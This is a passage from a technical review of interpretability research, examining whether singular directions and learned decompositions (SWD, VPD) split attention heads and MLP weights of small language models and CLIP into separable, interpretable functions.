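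| Multiplier | From "he" to "she" | From "she" to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Ahmad and colleagues write in the main text that interventions flip the predictions with perfect accuracy, but this is true in both directions only when they amplify the swap. A multiplier of 20 moves the logit difference on "he" prompts from about +2.5 to −42, far beyond anything the model produces by itself. The vectors they add point towards pronouns in the output, so a large enough multiple is bound to change the prediction.

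The experiment without amplification is more informative because it uses activations from the model's normal range. It lowered the logit difference by 3.6 on "he" prompts and 1.8 on "she" prompts. The reason for this gap is unclear, since on average the two swaps add opposite vectors to the stream and should have effects of similar size. Swapping only the masculine directions switched 8.9% of the "he" predictions, and swapping only the feminine ones switched 2.8% of the "she" predictions. The pronoun signal is evidently spread over several heads, and no single small part of it decides the answer on its own.

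Because the edit comes after the last layer, the results show only the directions' direct effect on the logits, not their effect through later heads. The group also reports the edit's effect only on pronouns. Changing an independent function should not disturb others, and testing that would require measuring the same edit's effect on unrelated predictions.

### Whether the directions are independent

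With the masks applied, GPT-2 small can approximate its own behaviour on two narrow tasks, and less clearly on a third, when only 3 to 9% of its singular directions carry prompt-specific information. This supports the claim that one behaviour uses few directions, but a head with a single broad function could give the same result. For example, a head that copies any token it attends to might need only a few of its 64 OV directions when those tokens are all names.

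Comparing masks for different tasks would be a better test of independence. If head 9.6 used one set of directions for IOI and another for an unrelated task, and deleting either set didn't affect performance on the other task, the head would contain two separable parts. Ahmad and colleagues report that directions 1 and 7 of this head respond to the same kinds of token in other tasks, which suggests that the directions have stable roles. But this is evidence of reuse, not independence, and the team didn't delete either direction to see which abilities would suffer.

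The pruning experiment also tests only one combination per task, so it can't establish separability. Some of the kept directions have intermediate mask values, such as 0.53 for direction 1 of head 9.6, so the method doesn't always show clearly what a task needs. Because the masks can only scale singular directions, the method can't find a function whose direction lies between two singular directions.

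Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They studied one small model on standard tasks and analysed each matrix by itself, so they could have missed functions that several components share. They also say they haven't established each direction's causal role in the model's behaviour, or fully separated causes from correlations. The paper's description of the directions as independent computations is therefore a stronger claim than its experiments support.

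### Sparse weight decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, published in August 2026, give up the requirement that a matrix's pieces be perpendicular. Instead they ask that each piece involve few of the matrix's inputs and outputs. Sparse weight decomposition (SWD) approximates a weight matrix as a product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

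W ≈ AB

The output matrix W of an MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. SWD places 768 intermediate units between them, each a rank-one piece that reads along one column of A and writes along one row of B. A budget limits the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. A unit has 1,536 connections on average if the budget is half the number of entries in W, and 768 if it is a quarter. A singular direction of W has 3,840 connections because nearly all of its entries are nonzero.

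To fit the factors, SWD collects a sample of the vectors h that reach the matrix and minimises the squared difference between hW and hAB. It holds B fixed, improves A by least squares and keeps only A's largest entries, then does the same for B, and repeats. With the larger budget, 16,384 tokens of text were enough to bring the model's loss within 0.001 of the original. With the smaller budget, the loss rose by 0.008. A variant needs no text and minimises the squared difference between W and AB directly. It approximates the weights more closely, but under tight budgets it changes the model's behaviour more.

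Yan and colleagues compared SWD with singular directions on one matrix, the MLP output matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They scored every unit by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the task's logit difference, kept the k units with the highest scores, and set each of the others to its average activation. They did the same with the exact SVD and with ten random sets of perpendicular writing directions. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, gender pronouns and completing the documentation of Python functions.

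SWD needed fewer connections than either alternative to preserve the same share of the logit difference, or to cause the same loss when the researchers removed the selected units. This is partly because its units are smaller. One singular direction uses as many connections as two and a half SWD units with the larger budget, or five with the smaller. The methods were closer when compared by number of units. SWD usually needed fewer, but singular directions and random directions were both competitive on IOI and in part of the documentation task.

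The IOI result is weak evidence about which split is right, because it concerns the MLP that Makelov's group had found to contribute little to the task. If a matrix hardly matters, a few units will be enough however it is divided. The same caution applies to the documentation task, where three units from the variant without text preserved 96% of the logit difference while the rest of the model remained intact.

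The number of connections also depends on the choice of coordinates. Each input coordinate of this matrix is a neuron, and GELU acts on each neuron separately, so it is meaningful for a unit to read from few of them. The outputs are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so a function that writes to 50 of them would write to nearly all 768 if the stream were rotated.

SWD is more compact than singular directions in one MLP matrix, but it introduces a small error that the SVD doesn't have. Yan and colleagues didn't compare the two methods on any attention head, which leaves open whether SWD would explain head 9.6 better. They also acknowledge that SWD's units aren't unique, since a different budget, text sample or starting point can produce different ones.

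The researchers applied SWD to attention when they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once. The accumulated errors brought the loss to 3.90, and further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. SWD factorises the query, key and value weights of all 12 heads in a layer together, so one unit can serve several heads. When the researchers deleted one query unit for layer 9, head 3, on the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked", the head's attention moved sharply towards the first word. The unit had been lowering that word's score and raising the scores of most later words. A single rank-one unit can therefore have a large and understandable effect on a head, though this was the clearest response among 2,160 combinations of prompt, head and unit pair.

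Yan and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 describe units that mattered for the greater-than task from the passages where each was most active. Four of the six units they display seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. The passages came from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and the excerpts they print are largely about lobsters. One unit's label, "species/name", is based on repeated mentions of *Homarus americanus*. More varied text might have led to different descriptions.

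In the output matrix of layer 8, the contributions of most pairs of units were almost uncorrelated, but this doesn't make the units separable, since an uncorrelated contribution can still be necessary. In the input matrix, the units' contributions add up before GELU, so the effect of one can depend on another. In the most useful test of independence, the group took each pair among the 128 units with the largest estimated effects and compared the result of removing both with the sum of the results of removing each one alone. The median discrepancy was 9% of the typical size of the single effects, and the largest was 22%. These are moderate for pairs, but a circuit that leaves out 300 units leaves out 44,850 pairs, and the discrepancies could add up. The singular directions that Ahmad and colleagues mask in MLP input matrices also add up before GELU, so they can interact in the same way.

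## When singular directions match the features a head uses, 2026

Merullo's, Ahmad's and Crovella's groups all look for an attention head's functions among its singular directions. The SVD is computed without any information about functions, so the singular directions match them only if training has aligned the functions with those directions.

### Two functions that the SVD mixes

Suppose a matrix M performs two functions of equal strength. One reads along r₁ = (1,0) and writes o₁. The other reads along r₂ = (0.6,0.8) and writes o₂, where o₁ and o₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. Then M = o₁r₁ᵀ + o₂r₂ᵀ, and

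MᵀM = r₁r₁ᵀ + r₂r₂ᵀ

which has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The eigenvectors of this matrix are M's singular reading directions, and its eigenvalues, 1.6 and 0.4, are the squares of their strengths. The stronger direction is (0.894, 0.447). Its cosine with r₁ is 0.894, and so is its cosine with r₂, so it lies exactly halfway between the two functions and isolates neither. It also writes o₁ and o₂ in equal parts. The weaker direction, (0.447, −0.894), is no better, with cosines of 0.447 and −0.447.

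On the input (0,1), the first function contributes nothing, so deleting it leaves the output, 0.8o₂, unchanged. The SVD's two pieces are not separable in this way. They contribute 0.4o₁ + 0.4o₂ and −0.4o₁ + 0.4o₂, so deleting either one halves the correct output and adds a false signal along o₁.

The SVD is certain to recover both functions only if they read along perpendicular directions, write along perpendicular directions and differ in strength. If r₂ were (0,1) but the strengths stayed equal, the SVD could return the two functions, but it could equally well return their sum and difference, or any other perpendicular pair. If r₂ were unchanged but the first function were ten times as strong as the second, the top singular direction would match r₁ almost perfectly. The other singular direction, which must be perpendicular to the top one, would have a cosine of only 0.80 with r₂.

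### A toy model that learns features and a head together

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked whether training produces this arrangement. They started from the toy model behind the pentagon example and added an attention head that compares one query token with several key tokens. Each token is a sum of features. A table T determines which tokens the head should attend to:

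target score = Σ T_ij f_i g_j

where f_i is the strength of feature i in the query token and g_j that of feature j in the key token. Most entries of T are zero. The others mark the feature pairs of interest, meaning those that should attract the head's attention. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's QK matrix at the same time, to reduce both the reconstruction error and the mismatch between the head's attention and the target. Since the features are known, the researchers can measure their cosine similarity with the singular vectors directly.

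Without a head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs of opposites, one pair per dimension. The group then added a head that should respond to one feature in the query and another in the key. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the corresponding query and key directions matched the two features. Those features also became perpendicular to the other 18, which moved into the remaining eight dimensions.

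A larger model had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, with target scores declining from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values reflected the target scores. These 40 features again became perpendicular to the other 60, which left about ten dimensions for those 60.

To see how alignment develops, the group followed four pairs in a 10-dimensional model over 10,000 training steps. The pairs aligned one at a time, starting with the one with the highest target score. The strongest query direction settled around step 1,500, aligned with a feature that had hardly moved. The next direction kept shifting until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly shifted too, towards a position perpendicular to the first feature. So the singular vectors moved towards the features, and the features also moved to positions an SVD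 can recover.

This second movement seems less plausible in a language model. The toy model has one head, so a feature can change direction to suit it. In GPT-2 small, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers share the residual stream, and a direction that suits one head may overlap with directions another head uses. Franco and colleagues list the use of a single head as a limitation.

In the toy model, alignment appeared with 10 to 30 features in 10 dimensions, with head sizes from 4 to 10, and with five random starting points. It failed when each feature occurred in less than about 4% of tokens, because the pairs were then too rare for the head to learn. In a preliminary test, it also appeared with rotary position embeddings. But every experiment with several pairs gave them different target scores, so none tested equal strengths, for which the SVD has no unique answer.

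Most of the experiments also had no more pairs of interest than the head had dimensions. When the group gave a head of size 5 between five and ten pairs, the pairs with the highest targets each kept their own singular direction, and all the others shared the weakest one. With ten pairs, roughly six would share that direction, so most pairs would lack their own direction even though most directions would still correspond to a single pair. The head cannot distinguish pairs that share a direction, and may respond to the query feature of one together with the key feature of another. An induction head that has to match any of 50,000 tokens through 64 dimensions is probably closer to this case than to one with no more pairs than dimensions.

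### What the theorems guarantee

One theorem concerns a head with fixed features and a single pair of interest, x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key. It states that the attention loss has a unique minimum at

W_QK = α(C_X⁻¹x₁)(C_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

where α is a positive number and C_X is the sum of xxᵀ over all the query features x. C_Y is the same sum for the key features. The proof starts from the fact that two sets of scores give the same attention only if they differ by a constant. If the tokens vary in every direction, two QK matrices can meet this condition on all inputs only if they are identical.

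The inverse matrices turn each feature into a detector that discounts the other features. Suppose the query features are (1,0) and (0.6,0.8), and the head detects only (1,0). C_X is then the same matrix as MᵀM above, and C_X⁻¹x₁ is (1, −0.75), which points along the singular vector (0.8, −0.6). This vector is perpendicular to (0.6,0.8), so the head does not respond to the unwanted feature. It is the right direction for the head to read along, but its cosine with (1,0) is only 0.8, which puts it 37 degrees away from the feature the head detects. Multiplying the singular vector by C_X recovers the direction of (1,0). Franco and colleagues call this anti-whitening, and it requires knowing how all the features are distributed.

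If the features are spread evenly, so that C_X and C_Y are multiples of the identity matrix, the detector and the feature coincide and the theorem guarantees exact alignment. But the theorem assumes the target attention pattern comes from a rank-one matrix of this form, which has only one singular direction. It therefore explains which direction a head with one function reads along, but not how an SVD could separate several functions.

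A second theorem allows for slightly uneven features. Let e be the largest deviation of C_X or C_Y from the identity, after scaling so that the average direction has a value of 1. With τ = 4e + 4e², the sine of the angle between the feature and the singular vector is less than τ/(1 − τ). At e = 0.05, the angle is at most about 15 degrees. Once e exceeds about 0.11, the bound is above 1 and no longer limits the angle.

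The group measured how uneven features are in a real model, using the 24,576 directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned for each layer of GPT-2 small. The deviation ranged from 10 to 55 depending on the layer, roughly 90 to 490 times the theorem's limit, so the theorem does not apply to GPT-2 small. A deviation of 10 means that the most crowded direction has 11 times the average value.

The group then tested whether alignment survives such uneven features. They froze the features of a 10-dimensional toy model, stretched them all along one random direction and trained only the head, on four pairs. With a stretch close to the largest deviation in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector was still above 0.75. Chance accounts for much of this, because a random direction in ten dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.61 with the closest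 of ten perpendicular axes. The 0.75 figure is also lower than the 0.894 in the two-function example, where the SVD fails to isolate either function. Anti-whitening improved the match significantly.

The last theorem addresses why features become perpendicular. It holds the QK matrix fixed, assumes that one pair is already aligned with the stronger of two singular directions, and adds a penalty for overlap between the two key features. The second key feature will be perpendicular to the first at the minimum of the loss if it can be so without making attention worse. But the theorem assumes a QK matrix with two perpendicular directions of unequal strength, so it does not show that a head would learn such a matrix. The evidence that several pairs align when learned together comes from the toy experiments.

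### An indirect test in Pythia and GPT-2

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with its singular vectors, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the two being aligned. If each singular direction matches one feature pair, and two tokens contain only a few of the pairs that the head uses, then only a few directions should contribute to the attention between those tokens. Franco and Crovella had used this sparsity to trace circuits.

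The group measured contributions to the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens. For contributions c_k, they calculated

S = (mean of |c_k|)² / (mean of c_k²)

For a head with 64 directions, S is 1 if all contributions have the same size and 1/64 if only one is nonzero. Normally distributed random contributions give about 0.64. In the toy model, S fell during training as the singular vectors aligned, but only for tokens that contained a pair of interest.

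For Pythia-160M, the researchers used one IOI prompt and 12 heads that earlier work had assigned to its circuit. The average S fell similarly over training. By the end, one to four singular directions were typically enough to account for a head's attention, although some heads needed more. The largest contributions often came from the weakest singular directions. In GPT-2 small, most heads also needed few directions across 128 IOI prompts.

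As a control, the group randomly rotated Pythia's singular vectors while keeping the singular values. The decline in S disappeared, which rules out the singular values as the cause. But the rotated pieces no longer add up to the head's QK matrix, so the control compares the head with a different head. It shows that the trained directions suit these tokens, but not that the SVD is the best way to split the matrix. A stronger control would split the same QK matrix into 64 other rank-one pieces and check whether the contributions became less sparse.

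The number of directions needed is weaker evidence than S, because noise also produces short lists of directions, as it does under Franco and Crovella's earlier rule. Sparsity may also have causes other than alignment. Franco and colleagues point out that some singular vectors in real models may match directions that many features share, instead of any one feature.

These results apply only to QK matrices. Neither the theorems nor the experiments consider whether the directions of OV matrices match features.

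### Concepts in the OV matrices of CLIP

CLIP models map images and text to vectors in a shared space, so a direction in the image network can be compared with the vectors of words. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons to interpret the OV matrices in the last four of the 24 layers of OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. These four layers have 16 heads each and 64 singular directions per head, for a total of 4,096 directions. They focused on the writing directions, which affect the final image vector most directly.

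Their method, COMP, describes each direction as a sum of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a collection of about 1.35 million words and phrases. It starts with the concept closest to the direction. At each later step it adds the concept γ with the highest value of

r·γ + λ × (average similarity of γ to the concepts already chosen)

where r is the part of the direction that the chosen concepts don't yet explain. The first term favours accuracy and the second favours a coherent list. For the strongest direction of head 8 in the last layer, the five concepts are all shades of red or red objects, such as "pink red" and "red telephone". The strongest direction of head 4 in layer 20 seems to stand for pairs, with "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards".

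Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the coherence of each list of concepts from 1 to 5, and measured accuracy by the cosine similarity between the original direction and the sum of its concepts. Taking the closest concepts gave coherent lists that reconstructed the directions poorly, and leaving out the coherence term gave better reconstructions from less related concepts. COMP did reasonably well on both measures. But it selects concepts for their similarity to one another, so a high coherence rating partly reflects the search and is not good evidence that the direction has one meaning. No method reconstructed all the directions perfectly, even with 50 concepts, but the model classified images almost as accurately when the group replaced the last layer's directions with their reconstructions.

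The experiments that edit the weights test the hypothesis more directly. The Waterbirds dataset includes birds shown against backgrounds that don't match their habitat, which tends to mislead CLIP. GPT-5-mini rated how closely each direction's concepts related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers zeroed the singular value of every direction rated 3 or higher. The table gives percent accuracy overall and for the group of images on which the model does worst.

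| What the edit removes | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| The same number of random directions | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads associated with backgrounds | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Directions associated with backgrounds | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The descriptions evidently identify directions with a specific effect, since removing random directions slightly lowers accuracy. The comparison with whole heads supports the hypothesis less, because removing heads already gives most of the improvement and the finer edit adds only 0.9 points overall and 2.6 in the worst group. If individual heads regularly combined information about backgrounds and birds, removing whole heads should have done much more harm.

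A similar edit for unsafe content had little effect. The group removed directions associated with topics such as violence and nudity, and reversed some that were moderately associated with them. They measured how often the model found the matching safe item among its top ten results. The rate rose only from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe images. A model trained for this purpose reached 46.3% and 62.3%. Information about unsafe content may also be in earlier layers or in the MLPs, or the directions may not separate it well enough to remove it.

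### Singular directions as gates in language models

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a head as a set of channels with singular vectors as gates. Information passes from one token to another if the receiving token has a component along a query direction and the source token has components along both the matching key direction and a reading direction of the OV matrix. This combines the SVDs of the head's QK and OV matrices, but a QK direction has no OV direction of its own. The head has one attention weight per pair of tokens, so any open QK gate lets through everything the OV matrix reads.

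The study covers ten models, from BERT-Base to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, but its results across models are mostly about words. The group measured how strongly each of 800 words changed a model's answers to 150 questions. Specific words, such as the names of famous people, changed the answers most. Vaguer words had less effect, and their internal vectors varied more from sentence to sentence, as if they took more of their meaning from context. In Llama 3.2-1B, the informative words also had larger components along each head's three strongest key directions and OV reading directions, which could explain why they act as sources. But longer vectors tend to have larger components along any direction, so the result doesn't show that these directions stand for particular features.

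Cho and colleagues interpreted the three strongest singular directions in each QK and OV matrix, treating the positive and negative ends of every singular vector separately. This gives 12,288 candidates for the 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. For Llama 3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they interpreted a random 20% of the heads. They searched 5 million tokens of text for the 16 passages where each candidate was most active, and a language model wrote a description from these passages. They then tested how well the description predicted which of 28 further passages activated the candidate, when 8 did and 20 did not. They scored the predictions with F1, which is high only if the predictions find most of the active passages and wrongly include few inactive ones. Random guessing would score 0.143.

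Some descriptions scored close to 1, but many scored zero. The researchers suggest that the directions with zero scores may respond to something more abstract than the wording of a text. They also do not take the high scores as evidence that the directions are meaningful, because other studies found that the same procedure can produce plausible descriptions of random features. The study is also limited because it covered only the three strongest directions, while in Pythia the largest contributions to attention often came from the weakest.

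The researchers' best example is head 25 in layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B. Its second QK direction links words about festivals on the query side to holidays and seasonal events on the key side, so that "pumpkin" attends to an earlier "Halloween". Setting the second singular value to zero weakened this attention. The head's strongest QK direction responds to places, with phrases like "from" and a location on the query side and abbreviations such as "NY" on the key side. This is a plausible case of one head with two functions. But the researchers report deleting a direction for only a few example heads, and they report only the effect on attention, so it remains unclear whether either function would work without the other.

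### From alignment to separability

Alignment implies separability in the ideal case, where every feature of interest lies exactly along its own singular direction and is perpendicular to all other features. If a token pair lacks one of the two features for a direction, that direction adds nothing to the attention score, so deleting any combination of such directions leaves the score unchanged. The 20- and 100-feature toy models come close to this case.

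The argument fails when alignment is only approximate. A feature with a cosine of 0.75 to its singular vector has about 44% of its squared length in other directions, so directions that belong to other pairs will also respond to it. Each response may be small, but the responses could add up across a head's 64 directions and a model's many heads. They can also cancel, in which case they would matter only if a researcher deleted some and kept the rest.

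None of the three studies tested whether a head's singular directions are separable in a language model. Franco's group measured which directions contribute to attention without deleting any, and Cho's group deleted only single directions in selected heads. The random deletions in CLIP come closest to such a test, because they removed arbitrary combinations of directions and lowered overall accuracy by only 1.5 points. But the researchers did not select directions that were unused on the images being tested, and they measured only accuracy. The 2026 results give reasons to expect that some singular directions in real models match features, but they don't establish that a head's singular directions are separable.

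## Decomposing a whole small language model, 2026

A decomposition method can train for separability, rather than test for it afterwards, by removing combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces and penalising any change in the output. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) removed random combinations. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues, a group led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, published a successor that searches for the most damaging combinations. They applied this method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, because APD was already in use), to every attention and MLP matrix of a small language model.

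### Searching for the most damaging combination

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and causal importance scores. As in SPD, a subcomponent with importance g can have any strength from g to 1. VPD still draws some of these strengths at random, but it also uses an adversary, an optimiser that looks for the strengths that do the most harm. The adversary repeats three steps:

1. Run the model with the current strengths and measure the KL divergence from the original model's output.
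2. Calculate how the divergence would change if each strength rose slightly.
3. Move every strength in the direction that increases the divergence, without leaving its permitted range.

VPD then adjusts the subcomponents and importance scores to reduce the divergence at the strengths the adversary has reached. In the earlier example of 60 idle pieces that write either d or −d, even a slight excess of d at the start leads the adversary to strengthen every piece that writes d and weaken every piece that writes −d, until it reaches the worst combination, which random masks practically never produce.

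A long search at every training step would be too slow, so the adversary takes three steps per batch of text and starts the next batch from the strengths it reached. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained a decomposition without the adversary. It did well under random masks, but the adversary could still find combinations that reproduced the model's output worse than chance.

VPD also replaces SPD's small importance networks with a single eight-layer transformer that scores all subcomponents together. This transformer attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which is useful because a key at one token may matter only if a later token has a matching query. Its dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times as many as the weights it scores. This size increases the concern that the importance scores perform part of the model's computation, though the masks limit this, as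 in SPD.

The other main addition is a penalty on subcomponents that many tokens need. Let s_c be the sum of subcomponent c's importance scores over a batch, each raised to a power p. SPD's penalty adds up the s_c. VPD adds a second penalty proportional to

Σ s_c · log₂(1 + s_c)

A piece with importance 1 on eight tokens adds 8 × log₂9, or about 25.4, to this sum. Two pieces that each have importance 1 on four tokens add a total of 2 × 4 × log₂5, or about 18.6. SPD's penalty is 8 in both cases, so only the new penalty favours the finer split, which the 64 ping-pong circuits require. The group chose this formula largely by trial and is not confident that it is the best one.

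### A lookup table that passes the weaker test

A deliberately bad decomposition shows why unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination. For every training input x, Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a piece θ_x that gives the right output on x by itself, with importance 1 on x and 0 on every other input. One further piece, with importance 0 everywhere, makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition needs only one piece on each input and reproduces every output perfectly when all the unneeded pieces are removed. But it is a lookup table that anyone could construct without looking inside the network, and it explains nothing about new inputs.

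Even a network with a single weight has such a decomposition. Suppose the network multiplies its input by 2 and the training data contains 1,000 inputs. Each input gets its own piece of size 2, and the leftover piece is −1,998, so the pieces sum to 2. With only the current input's piece present, the weight is 2 and the output is correct. But if the other pieces can be present in any combination, the weight can be anything from −1,996 to 2,000. Random masks would also reveal this flaw, but adversarially chosen masks matter for defects whose effects largely cancel under random ones.

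Separability also allows explanations of single inputs to be combined. If one set of pieces is enough for a prompt about brackets and another is enough for a prompt about pronouns, their union should be enough for both. Without separability, adding the pronoun pieces might spoil the answer about brackets, and correct explanations of single inputs would not together explain the model.

### The decomposed model

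The model has four layers with six attention heads each, and it represents each position with 768 numbers. It was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Of its 67 million parameters, 28 million are in the 24 matrices that VPD decomposed, and the rest are in the embedding. VPD used 9,972 of its 38,912 available subcomponents, counting those with an average importance above one in a million. Layers are numbered from zero.

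| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The 205 subcomponents needed for an average token contain at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the decomposed weights, so a researcher has less of the model to consider when studying one token. All 9,972 subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so they are not clearly a shorter description of the whole model than the weights are.

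Some of the attention matrices need few directions. The query matrix of layer 1 serves all six heads and could have rank 768, but only 15 of its subcomponents are in use, compared with 48 for the key matrix, 97 for the output matrix and 226 for the value matrix. This supports the claim that behaviour uses few directions, and does so on varied text instead of a narrow set of prompts such as IOI. It does not show that the weights have low rank, since the unused subcomponents also contribute to the sum.

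The strength of this support depends on how well the model works with only the needed pieces. The table gives this reduced model's loss on held-out text. It also gives what the group calls pretraining compute recovered, the share of its training run that the original model took to reach the same loss.

| What remains | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
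| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Using only the needed pieces raises the model's loss by 0.23, to 2.94, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about a fifth. The original model predicted text about that well after an eighth of its training. The fraction is this small because loss falls very slowly late in training. The only other such figure the group could find was 10%, for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. VPD decomposes the whole model, but the two models may not have used their training compute equally efficiently, so the figures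 aren't strictly comparable.

Together, the unneeded pieces still improve the model's predictions somewhat. Removing them all raises the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.13 for random masks, which leave them at half strength on average. If the pieces did nothing, removing them all would do no more damage than the random masks. Training VPD directly on complete removal could easily improve that result, but the group avoids this because a lookup table would also score well.

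### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder replaces an MLP with a wider layer in which only a few units, or features, are active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders, which each imitate one MLP, and cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. They then replaced all four MLPs at once. VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder for the same number of active pieces. This was also true when they counted active pieces per MLP or total active parameters instead.

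But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train to match the output of each layer. When the group trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer outperformed them. The results then depended on whether each transcoder received the original residual stream or the one altered by earlier transcoders.

| Method and test | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoders trained and tested on the original stream | 0.18 at best |
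| Transcoders trained and tested on the altered stream | 0.32 at best |
| Trained on the original stream, tested on the altered one | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Trained on the altered stream, tested on the original one | about 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD, in either test or with one MLP replaced at a time | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders seem to have learned to correct for one another's errors, so they fail when those errors change. VPD's subcomponents keep the original GELU, sum to the original weights, and are trained with many partial removals. Their stability is more relevant to separability than the lead was, because it shows that the subcomponents for one layer don't rely on a particular pattern of errors in other layers.

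To compare interpretability, the group asked a language model to pick out the one passage in a set that did not activate a given subcomponent or feature. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than features trained on the final output, but only when the group ignored importance scores below 0.1. Ignoring them seems reasonable, since it raises the loss by just 0.01.

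### A stable number of pieces, but not the same pieces

With more features available, transcoders tend to divide broad features into narrower ones. The group ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with similar loss and sparsity each time. (The earlier count of 9,972 uses a different criterion.) The number of transcoder features in use, however, grew almost in proportion to the number available.

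Separability explains the difference, because VPD's masks would leave the unneeded narrow pieces partly present, which would distort the output. SPD sometimes split functions too finely when its importance penalty was high, but the group has since traced most of this over-splitting to a technical flaw that let masks fall below zero.

The count is stable, but the pieces VPD finds only partly match between runs. The group repeated the decomposition with different random starting values and matched each direction in one run with the most similar direction in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing directions, 0.52 for reading directions, and only 0.28 for complete rank-one pieces, compared with 0.01 before training. Ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81 and cross-layer ones 0.61, but transcoders trained on the final output reached only 0.44 and 0.35.

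A cosine of 0.28 between two pieces means one accounts for only about 8% of the other's squared magnitude. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. These could all be separable, but it would then be hard to argue that any particular piece is a unit the model itself uses, because another run would divide the same computation differently. The algebra of low-rank matrices allows countless splits, and VPD's training evidently still permits many of them.

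### A previous-token function spread over several heads

VPD treats the query weights of all the heads in a layer as one matrix, so a subcomponent can span heads, as a function in attention superposition would. A query subcomponent has one reading direction v_Q and a separate writing vector u_Q for each head, with 128 numbers each. Key subcomponents have the same form. Before scaling, a head's attention score between positions i and j is then a sum over all pairs of one query and one key subcomponent:

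Σ (v_Q·x_i) (u_Q·R u_K) (v_K·x_j)

Here R is the rotation from the model's rotary position embeddings, and it depends only on the distance between i and j. Layer 1 uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which gives 720 such pairs in each head.

One of these pairs directs attention to the previous token and other recent ones. It consists of query subcomponent 316, which is needed on 96.7% of tokens, and key subcomponent 329, needed on 99.8%. Because both are active almost everywhere, their activity cannot tell the head which token came last. That information comes from the rotation, which acts on the 128 numbers two at a time. The middle factor of the product therefore has the form

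Σ a_k cos(ω_k τ − φ_k)

where τ is the distance, the ω_k are 64 fixed frequencies, and the a_k and φ_k depend on the two writing vectors. If every φ_k is close to ω_k, all the cosines peak at a distance of 1, and they fall out of step at longer distances. One query piece and one key piece are then enough to attend to the previous token, because the architecture supplies the rotation. The earlier angle-matching head had no such help and needed separate pieces for cosine and sine.

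The measured interaction has this general shape in several heads, where it is strong at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. The two subcomponents have their largest weights in head 1, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but also have substantial weights in others. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated query subcomponent 316, average attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been strong. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on these averages.

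This is good evidence that several heads share one attention function. The ablation matters because a subcomponent spans all the heads by default, so the weights alone would be little evidence of sharing. The heads may be copying different information from the recent tokens, since their OV matrices mostly read from and write to different parts of the residual stream, overlapping about as much as random matrices would. The group considers this evidence weak.

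Query subcomponent 316 also combines with key subcomponent 119, which is needed on 16% of tokens, to direct attention to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. Some heads attend to a nearby boundary, and another attends to one much further back. This function depends on both subcomponents, so studying only the query subcomponent would reveal little more than a tendency to attend to earlier tokens.

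Whether a subcomponent is needed can also depend on other tokens. Query subcomponent 308 responds to most forms of "to be" and to verbs such as "seems", but it is usually needed only after words like "it" or "there". A query affects attention only if an earlier token has a matching key. Two key subcomponents supply the matching keys, one active on "it" and the other mostly on "there", "here" and "it". The match is not very precise, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

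We can learn little from separability about subcomponents like 316 and 329, because they are almost always needed. If a layer performed two functions on every token, VPD's penalties would do little to separate them, just as SPD could split the identity matrix along any two perpendicular directions.

### Grouping subcomponents into larger functions

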